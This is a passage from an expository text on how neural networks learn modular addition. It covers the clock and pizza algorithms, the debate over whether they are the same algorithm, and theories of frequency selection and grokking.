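The most direct test compares the formulas with the logits. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's three main circles and calculated the logits of all 59 candidates for all 3,481 pairs. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance for each circle, and the clock formula about 75 percent. The formulas are so similar that the clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula perfectly, so the 75 percent figure doesn't mean that the network uses the clock algorithm for three-quarters of its computation.

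With all the circles in place, the clock formula instead fits the logits better than the pizza formula. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained 151 transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59. In the one they examined most closely, the clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in the complete network's logits, and the pizza formula explained 86 percent.

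They traced this to the accompanying frequencies. A ReLU unit outputs ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The |x|/2 term implements the pizza algorithm, and on its own it fitted the pizza formula with 99 percent of the variance explained. The x/2 term only rescales x, which lets the doubled frequency contribute a term of the same form as an accompanying pizza. This contribution compensates for the weak logits of near-opposite pairs, so the total looks more like a clock. In about 84 percent of hidden units across the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the strongest.

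This fits the small effect that accompanying circles have on Model A's accuracy. Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer has the highest logit, so a circle can make the logits much more even without correcting many answers.

The 95 percent fit that Nanda and colleagues reported does not by itself show that the network uses a clock, because it used the logits of the whole network, and a pizza with accompanying circles can produce an equally good fit. The products in the attention layer are better evidence of a clock, but they cover only two of the five frequencies.

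*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) both dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also calculated both of the measures above for many more networks, using every possible choice of a, b and c, and found that neither measure always separates constant from learned attention. Some overlap is to be expected even if the measures work, because a network with learned attention doesn't have to use the clock.

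### Attention rate and width

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that lay between Model A and Model B. In each attention head, they replaced the matrix of proportions with a mixture:

attention rate × learned matrix + (1 − attention rate) × constant matrix.

An attention rate of 0 gives Model A, and a rate of 1 gives Model B. The researchers trained every network on 80 percent of the addition table modulo 59, with a weight decay of 2 and 20,000 passes through the training data. They discarded the runs that didn't reach 100 percent held-out accuracy.

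They first trained one-layer transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings and randomly chosen attention rates. Among the networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates led to the pizza algorithm and high rates to the clock algorithm. The same transition appeared when they used GELU instead of ReLU, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the width from 32 to 512. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before clocks became more common than pizzas, and the boundary between the two algorithms was nearly a straight line. They attribute this to the relative strength of the attention and linear layers. Each attention head produces a single proportion per input however wide the network is, while the linear layers gain capacity with every added dimension. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly,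 because the embeddings, attention heads and MLP layer all grew together.

If the boundary continues in the same direction, a wide enough network should sometimes learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention (an attention rate of 1). Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 at this rate and, after several tries, found one that used the pizza algorithm, with a distance irrelevance of 0.16 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent. This single example shows that a network can use the pizza algorithm even when attention would allow it to multiply, but not how often this happens.

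The paper calls the transitions sharp but also describes the change as continuous. It suggests that some networks near the boundary are hybrids that use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. The algorithm can also change during training. In one run with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

Networks without attention don't always learn the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained several networks made only of embeddings, linear layers and ReLU units. When the network added the two embeddings before the first ReLU layer, an extra linear layer made it more pizza-like. When it received the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum, its distance irrelevance was usually very high, and its embeddings were less likely to be circular. So how a network first combines its inputs matters, as well as whether it has attention.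 Networks that added separate embeddings for the two inputs gave about the same results as those that used a shared embedding, so the difference comes from the addition.

### Networks without circular embeddings

Only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained divide cleanly into clocks and pizzas. The researchers selected networks by circularity, which is the share of variation in each of the first four principal components of the embeddings that a single wave can explain, averaged over the four. Networks counted as circular if they scored at least 99.5 percent, and Models A and B both scored about 99.8 percent.

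| Layers in the transformer | Networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 6.1% |

The cut-off is strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had slightly distorted circles. The measure is also computed for each component separately, so it doesn't test whether two components have the same frequency, which they need to form a circle.

Some of the excluded networks were clearly different, though. In one, the first principal component placed the numbers roughly along a line, in a rearranged order. In another, the first three components formed a looping three-dimensional curve resembling a Lissajous figure, the path of a point that oscillates at a different frequency in each direction. Networks without circular embeddings were more common at greater depths and also occurred at low attention rates.

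When Zhong and colleagues plotted the one-layer results without filtering out the non-circular networks, the transition between pizzas and clocks was noisier. Some of the deeper networks still had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity of a pizza. The researchers didn't work out how the non-circular networks add, so the algorithm is unidentified in about two-thirds of their one-layer transformers and about nine-tenths of the deeper ones.

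## Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms

Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks of similar design can learn different algorithms from the same addition table. This looked like a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. If the hypothesis is true, researchers who reverse-engineer one network can apply their explanation to many others. If it fails even for modular addition, a large model might contain several unrelated circuits for the same task.

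Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja of McGill University led two papers that defend the hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract procedure. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues went further, arguing that networks with constant and learned attention use the same algorithm and have the same internal geometry. An earlier version, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, concludes that the result "restores the universality hypothesis in this setting".

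### The disc and the torus

The geometric argument starts with the values that enter the ReLU units of the MLP layer, just after attention. McCracken and colleagues found that in one-layer networks, almost every hidden unit responds mainly to one frequency, and that its input is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

Here w is again the angle from each number to the next, and the phases φ and ψ set where the two waves peak. The formula adds a wave in a to a wave in b and contains no product of the two.

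Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved what shape such units produce together. If φ = ψ in every unit, the formula for the cosine of a sum turns the input into

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

All the units with this frequency then depend on the same two numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. If we plot their joint activity for every pair (a, b), the points lie in a plane and fill a disc, which is the pizza algorithm's disc of midpoints at twice the size.

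If the two phases are independent, the units depend on the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give the position of a on one circle and of b on another. The set of all such pairs is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 3 is opposite 9. Any unit with equal phases receives an input of zero from both pairs, so both map to the centre of the disc. A unit with φ = 0 and ψ = 90 degrees receives 1.37 from 1 and 7 but 1.00 from 3 and 9, so the pairs map to different points on the torus. The disc is a linear projection of the torus, obtained by adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles.

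The theorem's claim that unequal phases always give a torus isn't quite right. If ψ differs from φ by the same amount in every unit, the result is still a disc, with one circle turned relative to the other. Zhong and colleagues had found a pizza of this kind in a network with separate embeddings for its two inputs.

A pure clock would produce a circle rather than either of these shapes, because its attention layer would output the point at angle w(a + b). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that this circle can't occur under the theorem, and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But the theorem assumes units that contain no products, which already rules out the clock. The conclusion therefore depends on how well real networks fit the assumed formula.

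### The comparison of 703 networks

To find out which shape networks learn, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four designs on addition modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with constant and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention, and their MLP received either the sum of the two embeddings or the two embeddings side by side. (The paper gives 703 as the total number of networks in one place and as the number for each design in another.)

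For each hidden unit, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that produced the strongest response. If the unit's phases match, both waves peak at the same number, so a = b. A network that adds the embeddings first must have matching phases, because its units receive only the sum. Constant attention almost forces the phases to match too. A network that receives the embeddings side by side has separate weights for each input, so nothing forces its phases to match. It was unclear whether the phases would match with learned attention.

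With learned attention, the strongest responses clustered near a = b, almost as they did with constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. They also applied it to the two measurements that Zhong and colleagues had used to separate clocks from pizzas.

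| Designs compared | Pair with strongest response | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Summed embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Summed embeddings and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

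The two kinds of transformer are the most similar pair in every column. All the differences are statistically significant, including the smallest.

The researchers then computed Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, using 100 random starts for each design with one, two and three layers. The Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the network with summed embeddings mostly had discs, while the network with side-by-side embeddings had a torus. From the second layer on, those three designs had either a disc or a circle, and the side-by-side network had a circle. In the logits, most networks had a circle. The software also reported some discs there, but the ones the researchers checked by hand were rings with holes too small for it to detect.

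They also downloaded Model A and Model B, the original examples of a pizza and a clock, and examined one frequency in each. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the hidden units' inputs, and the points formed a disc. The units in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Model B, which Zhong and colleagues had presented as a typical clock, therefore had the disc expected of a pizza.

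### The MLP layer as numerical integration

The shape of the first layer doesn't explain how the ReLU units compute the answer. Zhong and colleagues showed that many hidden units together double the midpoint's angle, but they didn't explain why. Without an explanation, the only way to check the whole MLP layer is to run it on every pair of inputs.

Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the phases. In their main example, a transformer with constant attention, a hidden unit with input phase φ adds to the logit of candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. The phases are also spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units then approximates an integral:

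∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w(a + b − c),

with φ running from −π to π. This is numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each hidden unit supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines the height, and its weights determine the width. Multiplying the result by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, gives the pizza's logit.

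The earlier circuit of absolute values is the same sum with only eight ReLU units, whose phases are 45 degrees apart. Trained networks are more accurate because they use more rectangles.

With this account, the layer can be checked without running it on all 3,481 pairs, by looking at each unit's phase and weights once and calculating how far the rectangles could be from the curve. In the main example, which had 512 hidden units and four frequencies, the upper bound on the error was between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. A bound below 100 percent is better than assuming that the layer outputs nothing, but the actual error was only 3 to 5 percent. Much of the layer's accuracy comes from errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles, which Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to take into account.

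The account fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 transformers that Yip and colleagues trained, each hidden unit's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In 78 of those 100, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases on every circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports doubled phases in two-layer networks.

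A torus leads to a different result. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases can add modulo any odd prime. Each unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. If we average one unit's contribution to the logit over the possible phases, we get

- equal phases: (2/3π) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c);
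- independent phases: (4/3π²) cos w(a + b − c).

Independent phases replace the pizza's factor with its average, 2/π, which is the same for every pair of inputs. This gives the clock's logit without multiplication in the attention layer. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that a network with 1,024 hidden units trained on addition modulo 15 learned independent, evenly distributed phases.

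This probably explains a puzzling result from 2023. Zhong and colleagues found that networks without attention had very high distance irrelevance, as clock networks do, if they received the embeddings side by side. High distance irrelevance therefore shows that the right answer's logit doesn't depend on a − b, but not that the network multiplies its inputs.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

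McCracken and colleagues describe more abstractly what clocks, pizzas and torus networks have in common. Their model is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace addition modulo a large number with addition modulo its factors, provided the factors have no common divisor.

For example, because 91 is 7 × 13, we can add 60 and 41 modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. Modulo 7 they are 4 and 6, which add up to 3. Modulo 13 they are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10, which is the right answer.

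A network could do this with two circles. On a circle with frequency 13, numbers that differ by 7 share the same point, so all 13 candidates with the right remainder modulo 7 get the highest logit. A circle with frequency 7 does the same for remainders modulo 13. When the network adds the logits from both circles, only 10 gets the highest logit from both. A set of numbers that share a remainder is called a coset.

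A prime modulus has no such factors, so no two numbers share a point on any circle. But some numbers are close together, and their logits are almost equal. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours on a circle an approximate coset. Model A, which adds modulo 59, has main circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If the right answer is 10, the five candidates with the highest logits on each circle are:

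- frequency 17: 55, 3, **10**, 17, 24
- frequency 3: 29, 49, **10**, 30, 50
- frequency 44: 2, 6, **10**, 14, 18

Each circle narrows the answer to a list of candidates, and only 10 is on all three lists. This procedure works the same way whether the network found the candidates with a clock, a pizza or a torus.

The theory also predicts how many circles a network needs. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies and gives each circle equal weight. The right answer then has a total logit of m. Using a partly heuristic derivation, McCracken and colleagues conclude that if m is greater than the natural logarithm of p, there is at least an even chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other by more than 0.15m. For p = 59, the logarithm is 4.1, and most of the transformers that Yip and colleagues trained had three to five main frequencies. In transformers trained with moduli from 7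 to 4,013, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that each first-layer hidden unit responds only to an approximate coset, which is a run of neighbouring points on a circle. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their definition lets the run be as long as the whole circle. A typical ReLU unit responds to about half of it. They acknowledge that any unit with a wave-shaped response satisfies the theorem, so the theorem adds little to the observation that the units respond in waves.

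The evidence that networks tend to learn exact cosets is mixed. Modulo 66, networks learned the frequencies that produce them more often than others, but in 100,000 runs modulo 91, MLPs learned all frequencies about equally often. Networks with one hidden layer and no separate embedding layer are an exception to the logarithmic rule. They learn about p/2 frequencies, which is every distinct one, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

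They also say they have explained the networks without circular embeddings, whose algorithm Zhong and colleagues did not identify. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 91, two principal components with the same frequency formed a circle, while two with different frequencies formed a looping Lissajous curve. The curve therefore came from plotting parts of two circles against each other.

This can't be the whole explanation. The circularity score that Zhong and colleagues used checks each component separately, so a network whose components were all pure waves would have passed. The excluded networks must have had components that mixed several waves. That can happen when two circles are about equally large, because principal component analysis separates them only by size. If so, many of the excluded networks may also use ordinary circles.

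### How strong is the case against the clock?

The McGill papers claim that most of the networks people call clocks don't use the clock algorithm internally, and the evidence supports this. An early short version, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, makes a different claim, that clock and pizza circuits are "topologically and geometrically equivalent". This is wrong as a statement about the two algorithms, because the clock's circle has a hole and the pizza's disc doesn't.

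The disc in Model B is good evidence for this, because it comes from the network that was supposed to be a clock. McCracken and colleagues also tested this more directly by replacing the inputs of first-layer hidden units with fitted waves that contained no products of a and b. For most combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the transformers still answered every pair correctly. If products from the attention layer had been essential, accuracy should have dropped. However, accuracy is an insensitive measure, because a network's logits can change a lot without changing its answer.

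These networks do some multiplication. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with learned attention, some hidden units contain an additional wave in a + b, which requires multiplying the inputs. They describe attention as a "weak non-linearity". This fits the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, in which attention heads multiplied the inputs for two of the five main frequencies. The clock's multiplication seems to be a real but small part of the computation.

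Small parts can affect accuracy, though. With only one circle, Model A failed for certain values of a − b, but Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. Both models have a disc in their first layer, so the disc doesn't explain this difference. It could come from products, slightly unequal phases or compensating circles, and telling these apart would require removing each from Model B in turn.

The comparison of designs is less conclusive than the check on Model B. Zhong and colleagues identified pizzas by their logits and found one in a network with fully learned attention, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treated every network with learned attention as a clock. If many of those networks were pizzas by Zhong and colleagues' 2023 definition, the two groups of networks would look alike even if clocks also existed.

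Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' training settings may have made pizzas more common. Zhong and colleagues used 512 hidden units and trained on 80 percent of the table, with all the training data in each step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used 1,024 hidden units and trained on 90 percent of the table, with 59 examples in each step. They also regularized the weights differently, with a much smaller coefficient. The number of hidden units could matter most, because Zhong and colleagues attribute the pizza to linear layers that are strong relative to attention.

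The two original measurements don't settle the question either. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the two kinds of transformer are close on both, but in their table they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". In the appendix they also conclude that both kinds are "far from vector addition", although in the main text they identify the transformers' first-layer shape as the disc that vector addition produces.

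Part of the confusion comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how easily one can tell two groups apart, not how differently they compute. Networks with summed embeddings and transformers with constant attention have a discrepancy of 1.27 in gradient symmetricity, even though both learn a disc. Individual transformers with learned attention ranged widely on both measurements and overlapped with those with constant attention, which suggests a continuous range rather than two separate types.

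The MIT group does not appear to have published a reply. Other researchers still use the distinction. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) describes the clock and the pizza as "qualitatively different" mechanisms.

### Three standards of sameness

Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on what we compare. If we compare only their answers, they are the same, but so is a lookup table with all 3,481 answers. By the stricter standard of matching logits, they are different, because their ideal formulas differ by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Most trained networks lie between the two formulas. Yip and colleagues even found that the complete logits of a constant-attention network fit the clock's formula better than the pizza's.

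If the internal geometry has to match, the ideal algorithms are again different, but the trained transformers with constant and learned attention are nearly the same. Networks with a torus are harder to classify. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put them in the same family as networks with a disc because the disc is a projection of the torus. This standard is generous, because the projection creates the pizza's main weakness by bringing nearly opposite pairs close together.

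Matching geometry in one layer also doesn't guarantee that the later layers do the same thing. The sum of two points on a circle determines the two points, apart from their order, unless the sum is zero, which never happens when p is odd. The disc therefore contains enough information to compute either the clock's logits or the pizza's.

If only the abstract procedure has to match, clocks, pizzas and torus networks all use the same algorithm. Each places the numbers on several circles, finds the candidates near a + b on each circle and adds up the results. This standard would still exclude a network that stored every answer, or one that added the numbers along a line and subtracted p whenever the total reached p. McCracken and colleagues compare the differences between clocks and pizzas to those between two programs that run the same search algorithm but store their data differently.

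That comparison works for predicting what a new network will learn, and in this sense the evidence supports universality for modular addition. It works less well for predicting a network's mistakes, because a pizza network with too few circles fails on nearly opposite numbers and a clock network doesn't. Predicting where a network will fail still requires finding out how it combines its inputs.

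## Why training produces circles, and which ones survive

The 2022 effective loss can't explain why networks that add modulo p arrange their embeddings in circles, because it has the same value for every centred arrangement when the training set contains the whole addition table. A better explanation starts from a symmetry of the table. If we add 1 to the first number in every entry, every answer goes up by 1 and the table is otherwise unchanged.

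Waves fit this symmetry because shifting cos(wa) by one number changes its phase but not its frequency. (As before, w = 2πk/p is the angle from each number to the next.) *Probability-Signature Dynamics* applies this to two-layer networks, where the leading terms of the gradient depend on how often inputs and answers occur together in the training data. For modular addition, these statistics are shifts of this kind. A process that treats all shifts alike can make a wave larger or smaller but can't change its frequency, so training acts on each frequency almost separately. Any other pattern, such as a spike at one number, mixes frequencies that grow at different rates, so it loses its shape.

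### A solution written out by hand

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov gives explicit weights for a network built from such waves. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the total. A unit with frequency k has these weights:

- cos(wa + φ₁) for the first input,
- cos(wb + φ₂) for the second input,
- cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) for the candidate answer c.

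The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random and differ from unit to unit. Squaring the sum of the two input weights gives

1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

Only the fourth term depends on a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight produces ½cos w(a + b − c), in which the phases have cancelled. Every other product still contains a random phase. For the right answer, the wanted terms from N units add up to N/2, while the leftovers partly cancel and typically total about √N. With 100 units, the wanted terms total 50 and the leftovers about 10. With 10,000 units, the totals are 5,000 and about 100. For a wrong answer, the wanted terms also cancel, because the units have different frequencies.

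Gromov trained this network with plain gradient descent and no regularization. It grokked, and its weights came close to the formula. Its weight norms began to grow as it started to generalize. The output phase was usually near the sum of the two input phases, especially with the AdamW optimizer. Trained networks also needed fewer units than the formula with random phases, because training adjusts the phases so that the leftover terms cancel better. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between the formula for k = 11 and one hidden unit in a different trained model, though a single unit is only an illustration.

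Waves can solve the task, but other solutions exist. Even in a network of squaring units, some sets of weights give the right answer for every entry while each unit mixes many frequencies.

### Margin maximization

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training should prefer single frequencies. The margin of an entry in the addition table is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the margin of a network is its smallest margin over the whole table. Larger weights give larger margins, so networks should be compared with the overall size of their weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that as a penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimize the training loss (cross-entropy plus the penalty) approach the largest margin possible for their size.

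To find that maximum, Morwani and colleagues first calculated how much one hidden unit adds to the average margin. The result is a sum over frequencies. Each term involves three waves, one in each set of input weights and one in the output weights, and equals the product of their sizes when their phases match as in Gromov's solution.

Concentrating on one frequency makes this product larger. Suppose the squares of all the sizes must add up to 1. If the unit uses one frequency, each of the three waves has size 1/√3, and their product is 0.19. If it splits the total equally between two frequencies, each of the six waves has size 1/√6, and the two products add up to 0.14.

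The smallest margin can't exceed the average margin, and Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that reaches this limit. In that network, every entry has the same margin, and for each entry all the wrong answers have equal logits. Logits with one peak and equal values everywhere else contain every frequency, so the network needs them all.

Their theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring units and the whole table as training data. The largest margin is

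√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)),

and any network that achieves it has one frequency in each unit and uses every frequency at least once. The theorem measures size in an unusual way, by cubing each unit's norm, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. A unit's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so splitting a unit into several smaller ones costs nothing. The ordinary weight norm would favour fewer, larger units.

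In experiments on addition modulo 71, networks of squaring units trained with the matching penalty approached the predicted margin, and nearly all of each unit's input weights were at one frequency. ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty came close, and a typical unit had about 90 percent of its power at its main frequency.

The theorem describes the best possible weights, but gradient descent may not reach them. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) points out that the theorem also doesn't predict when the structure forms. Still, the theorem gives a reason why networks with one hidden layer and no separate embeddings learn every distinct frequency, which McCracken and colleagues had observed but couldn't explain. Networks with an embedding layer usually keep only a few frequencies.

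### Competition between circles

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a later MIT study that Liu and Tegmark supervised, examines why only a few circles remain. The network had 128-dimensional embeddings, which it concatenated and passed to two hidden layers of 100 units. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency as the squared size of its component in the embeddings. Random embeddings contain all (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies (29 when p = 59) at roughly similar strength. After training, three to five were left, and the rest had shrunk almost to zero.

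To test whether the starting values determine which frequencies survive, the researchers reused each of ten random embeddings in 50 runs with different decoders and training sets. Frequencies that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the strength of one frequency before training. It nearly always survived when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation that initial strength affects survival.

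Starting strength didn't fully determine which frequencies survived. In another experiment, training started with two strong frequencies and all the others near zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes the second strongest died out and one that had started near zero grew instead.

Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used starting strength and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 percent accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will disappear would be right 83 to 90 percent of the time, so the classifier did no better than this baseline unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups.

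The number of circles that survived rose with p and the embedding dimension, and fell as weight decay increased from zero. Without weight decay, a circle for every frequency survived and the network didn't generalize. In a trained network, one circle couldn't solve the task and two still left a considerable loss, but three brought the loss close to zero. Weight decay therefore removes circles, but several remain because low loss requires them.

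Ding and colleagues also looked for equations that describe the competition. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, but these had so many adjustable terms that the calculated paths became unstable. A linear version worked better:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij x_j + b_i,

where x_i is the strength of frequency i. A negative A_ij means that frequency j holds frequency i back, and a positive one means that it helps. The fit remained good when they forced most of these coefficients to be zero.

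The equations describe a run after it has finished, since their coefficients are fitted to that run. They also don't explain the effect of starting strength. A stable linear system ends at the same values, −A⁻¹b, wherever it starts, so if the fitted systems are stable, the starting values can affect the final ones only through coefficients that differ between runs.

### How one frequency wins a hidden unit

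*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by a group at Yale, derives the competition between frequencies from the training rule instead of fitting it. The network it studies has squaring units and no trainable embeddings, and is trained on the whole addition table from very small starting weights. At first, the network gives every candidate answer nearly the same probability. While that lasts, each hidden unit develops independently of the others, and so does each frequency within it.

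For one frequency in one unit, let r be the size of its wave in the input weights and q the size in the output weights. Let δ be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase, which is zero in a working solution. Then

dr/dt = 2prq cos δ,

dq/dt = pr² cos δ,

dδ/dt = −p(4q + r²/q) sin δ.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its other equations imply a plus.)

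Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger waves align faster, so small advantages become large ones. Suppose two frequencies are already aligned, with r = √2q for both, so that dq/dt = 2pq². If one starts 10 percent larger, it will be 11 times as large as the other by the time it has grown a hundredfold. At this stage one frequency outgrows the others, but they don't suppress one another, which differs from the interactions that Ding and colleagues fitted.

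The Yale group proved that when a unit's frequencies start at equal size, the one with the best-aligned phases comes to dominate the unit. The group calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

The main experiment trained a network with 512 ReLU units on the whole addition table modulo 23. Each unit ended up with one frequency, and together the units covered all 11. After training, the researchers replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance, with x or x³. The network relies on the part of ReLU that treats x and −x alike, which supports using squaring units in the theory.

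Memana gives a counterexample in which training a single hidden unit on modular addition did not lead to a single frequency, so training does not always produce this result.

The theory also has to be consistent with the three to five circles that survived in the MIT study. In the Yale network, every hidden unit has its own weights for every number, so different units can settle on different frequencies. In the MIT network, all the units read the same embeddings, so a frequency that disappears from the embeddings is unavailable to every unit. This probably explains much of the difference. The training rule also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts how many input frequencies a network needs to recover 95 percent of its full test accuracy modulo 31. The average was 6.7 after ordinary training with Adam and 9.3 with an alternative learning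 rule called DFC.

The theory assumes training on the whole table, which leaves no held-out pairs, so grokking can't be derived from it. The Yale group's account of grokking comes instead from measurements of networks trained on 75 percent of the table with strong weight decay. Each unit first acquired a mixture of frequencies that fitted the training data. Then the main frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply even though the weight norm was still rising. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy slowly approached 100 percent.

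### Why features keep changing after the data fit

Once a network fits its training data, something must still push its features to change. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, that push comes from error that weight decay leaves behind. They assume squared error and a two-layer ReLU network without biases. As before, let S measure how strongly training can change the output in one direction useful for addition. If S stayed fixed, training would settle with a fraction

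2γ / (S + 2γ)

of that part of the answer still missing, where γ is the weight decay. With γ = 0.01, the missing part is 2 percent when S = 1 but 50 percent when S = 0.02. The error is largest, in relative terms, in the directions that the current features represent worst.

This error then increases S, while weight decay reduces it. Together, these effects give the growth equation behind their boundaries between memorization and grokking. The increase depends on the assumption that correcting the output in one direction makes later corrections in that direction easier. Pracher and colleagues infer this from experiments but don't prove it.

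They tested the idea on addition modulo 97, training on half of the table. The neural tangent kernel, which reflects the network's current features, became more periodic between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. The features kept improving, but the experiment doesn't show that leftover error was the cause. The predicted inverse relation between delay and weight decay doesn't show this either, because linear models with fixed features have the same relation, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. The theory also can't explain Gromov's networks, which grokked without weight decay.

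Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that networks trained with cross-entropy kept learning features. Their unusual training rule fixes the length of each step however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. In all 20 runs modulo 31, held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90 percent between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while every training answer stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8 percent.

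The share of the hidden units' variation that depends only on a + b rose from about 2 to 12 percent. Even the ideal network of squaring units reaches only 40 percent, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. When the researchers fitted a new output layer to the same features, using only the training pairs, it reached 90 percent held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the features were good enough well before the network's own output layer made full use of them.

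### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, removed the neural network altogether. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. A standard kernel machine measures similarity by a fixed formula, so it can't learn features. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, updates the formula by repeating three steps:

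1. Solve for the predictor that fits the training data exactly.
2. Measure how sensitive its output is to each combination of inputs, by averaging the products of its gradients over the training data. This gives a matrix.
3. Use the square root of that matrix to reweight the inputs, and start again.

At the start of training, two pairs are similar under the quadratic formula only if they share a number in the same position. This measure of similarity is no more helpful for addition than the initial kernel of a wide network.

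Modulo 61, held-out accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100 percent. Training loss was zero in every round. Meanwhile, important blocks of the feature matrix gradually became circulant, meaning each row is the previous row shifted by one place (in the opposite direction for some tasks). The distance from this pattern fell almost steadily over the first ten rounds, before most of the improvement in accuracy.

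Circulant matrices have the same shift symmetry as the addition table, and waves are the patterns that these matrices change only in size and phase. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features does the same Fourier calculation that researchers had found in neural networks. The proof uses the whole addition table and a separate feature matrix for each answer, so it doesn't cover the kernel machine that grokked.

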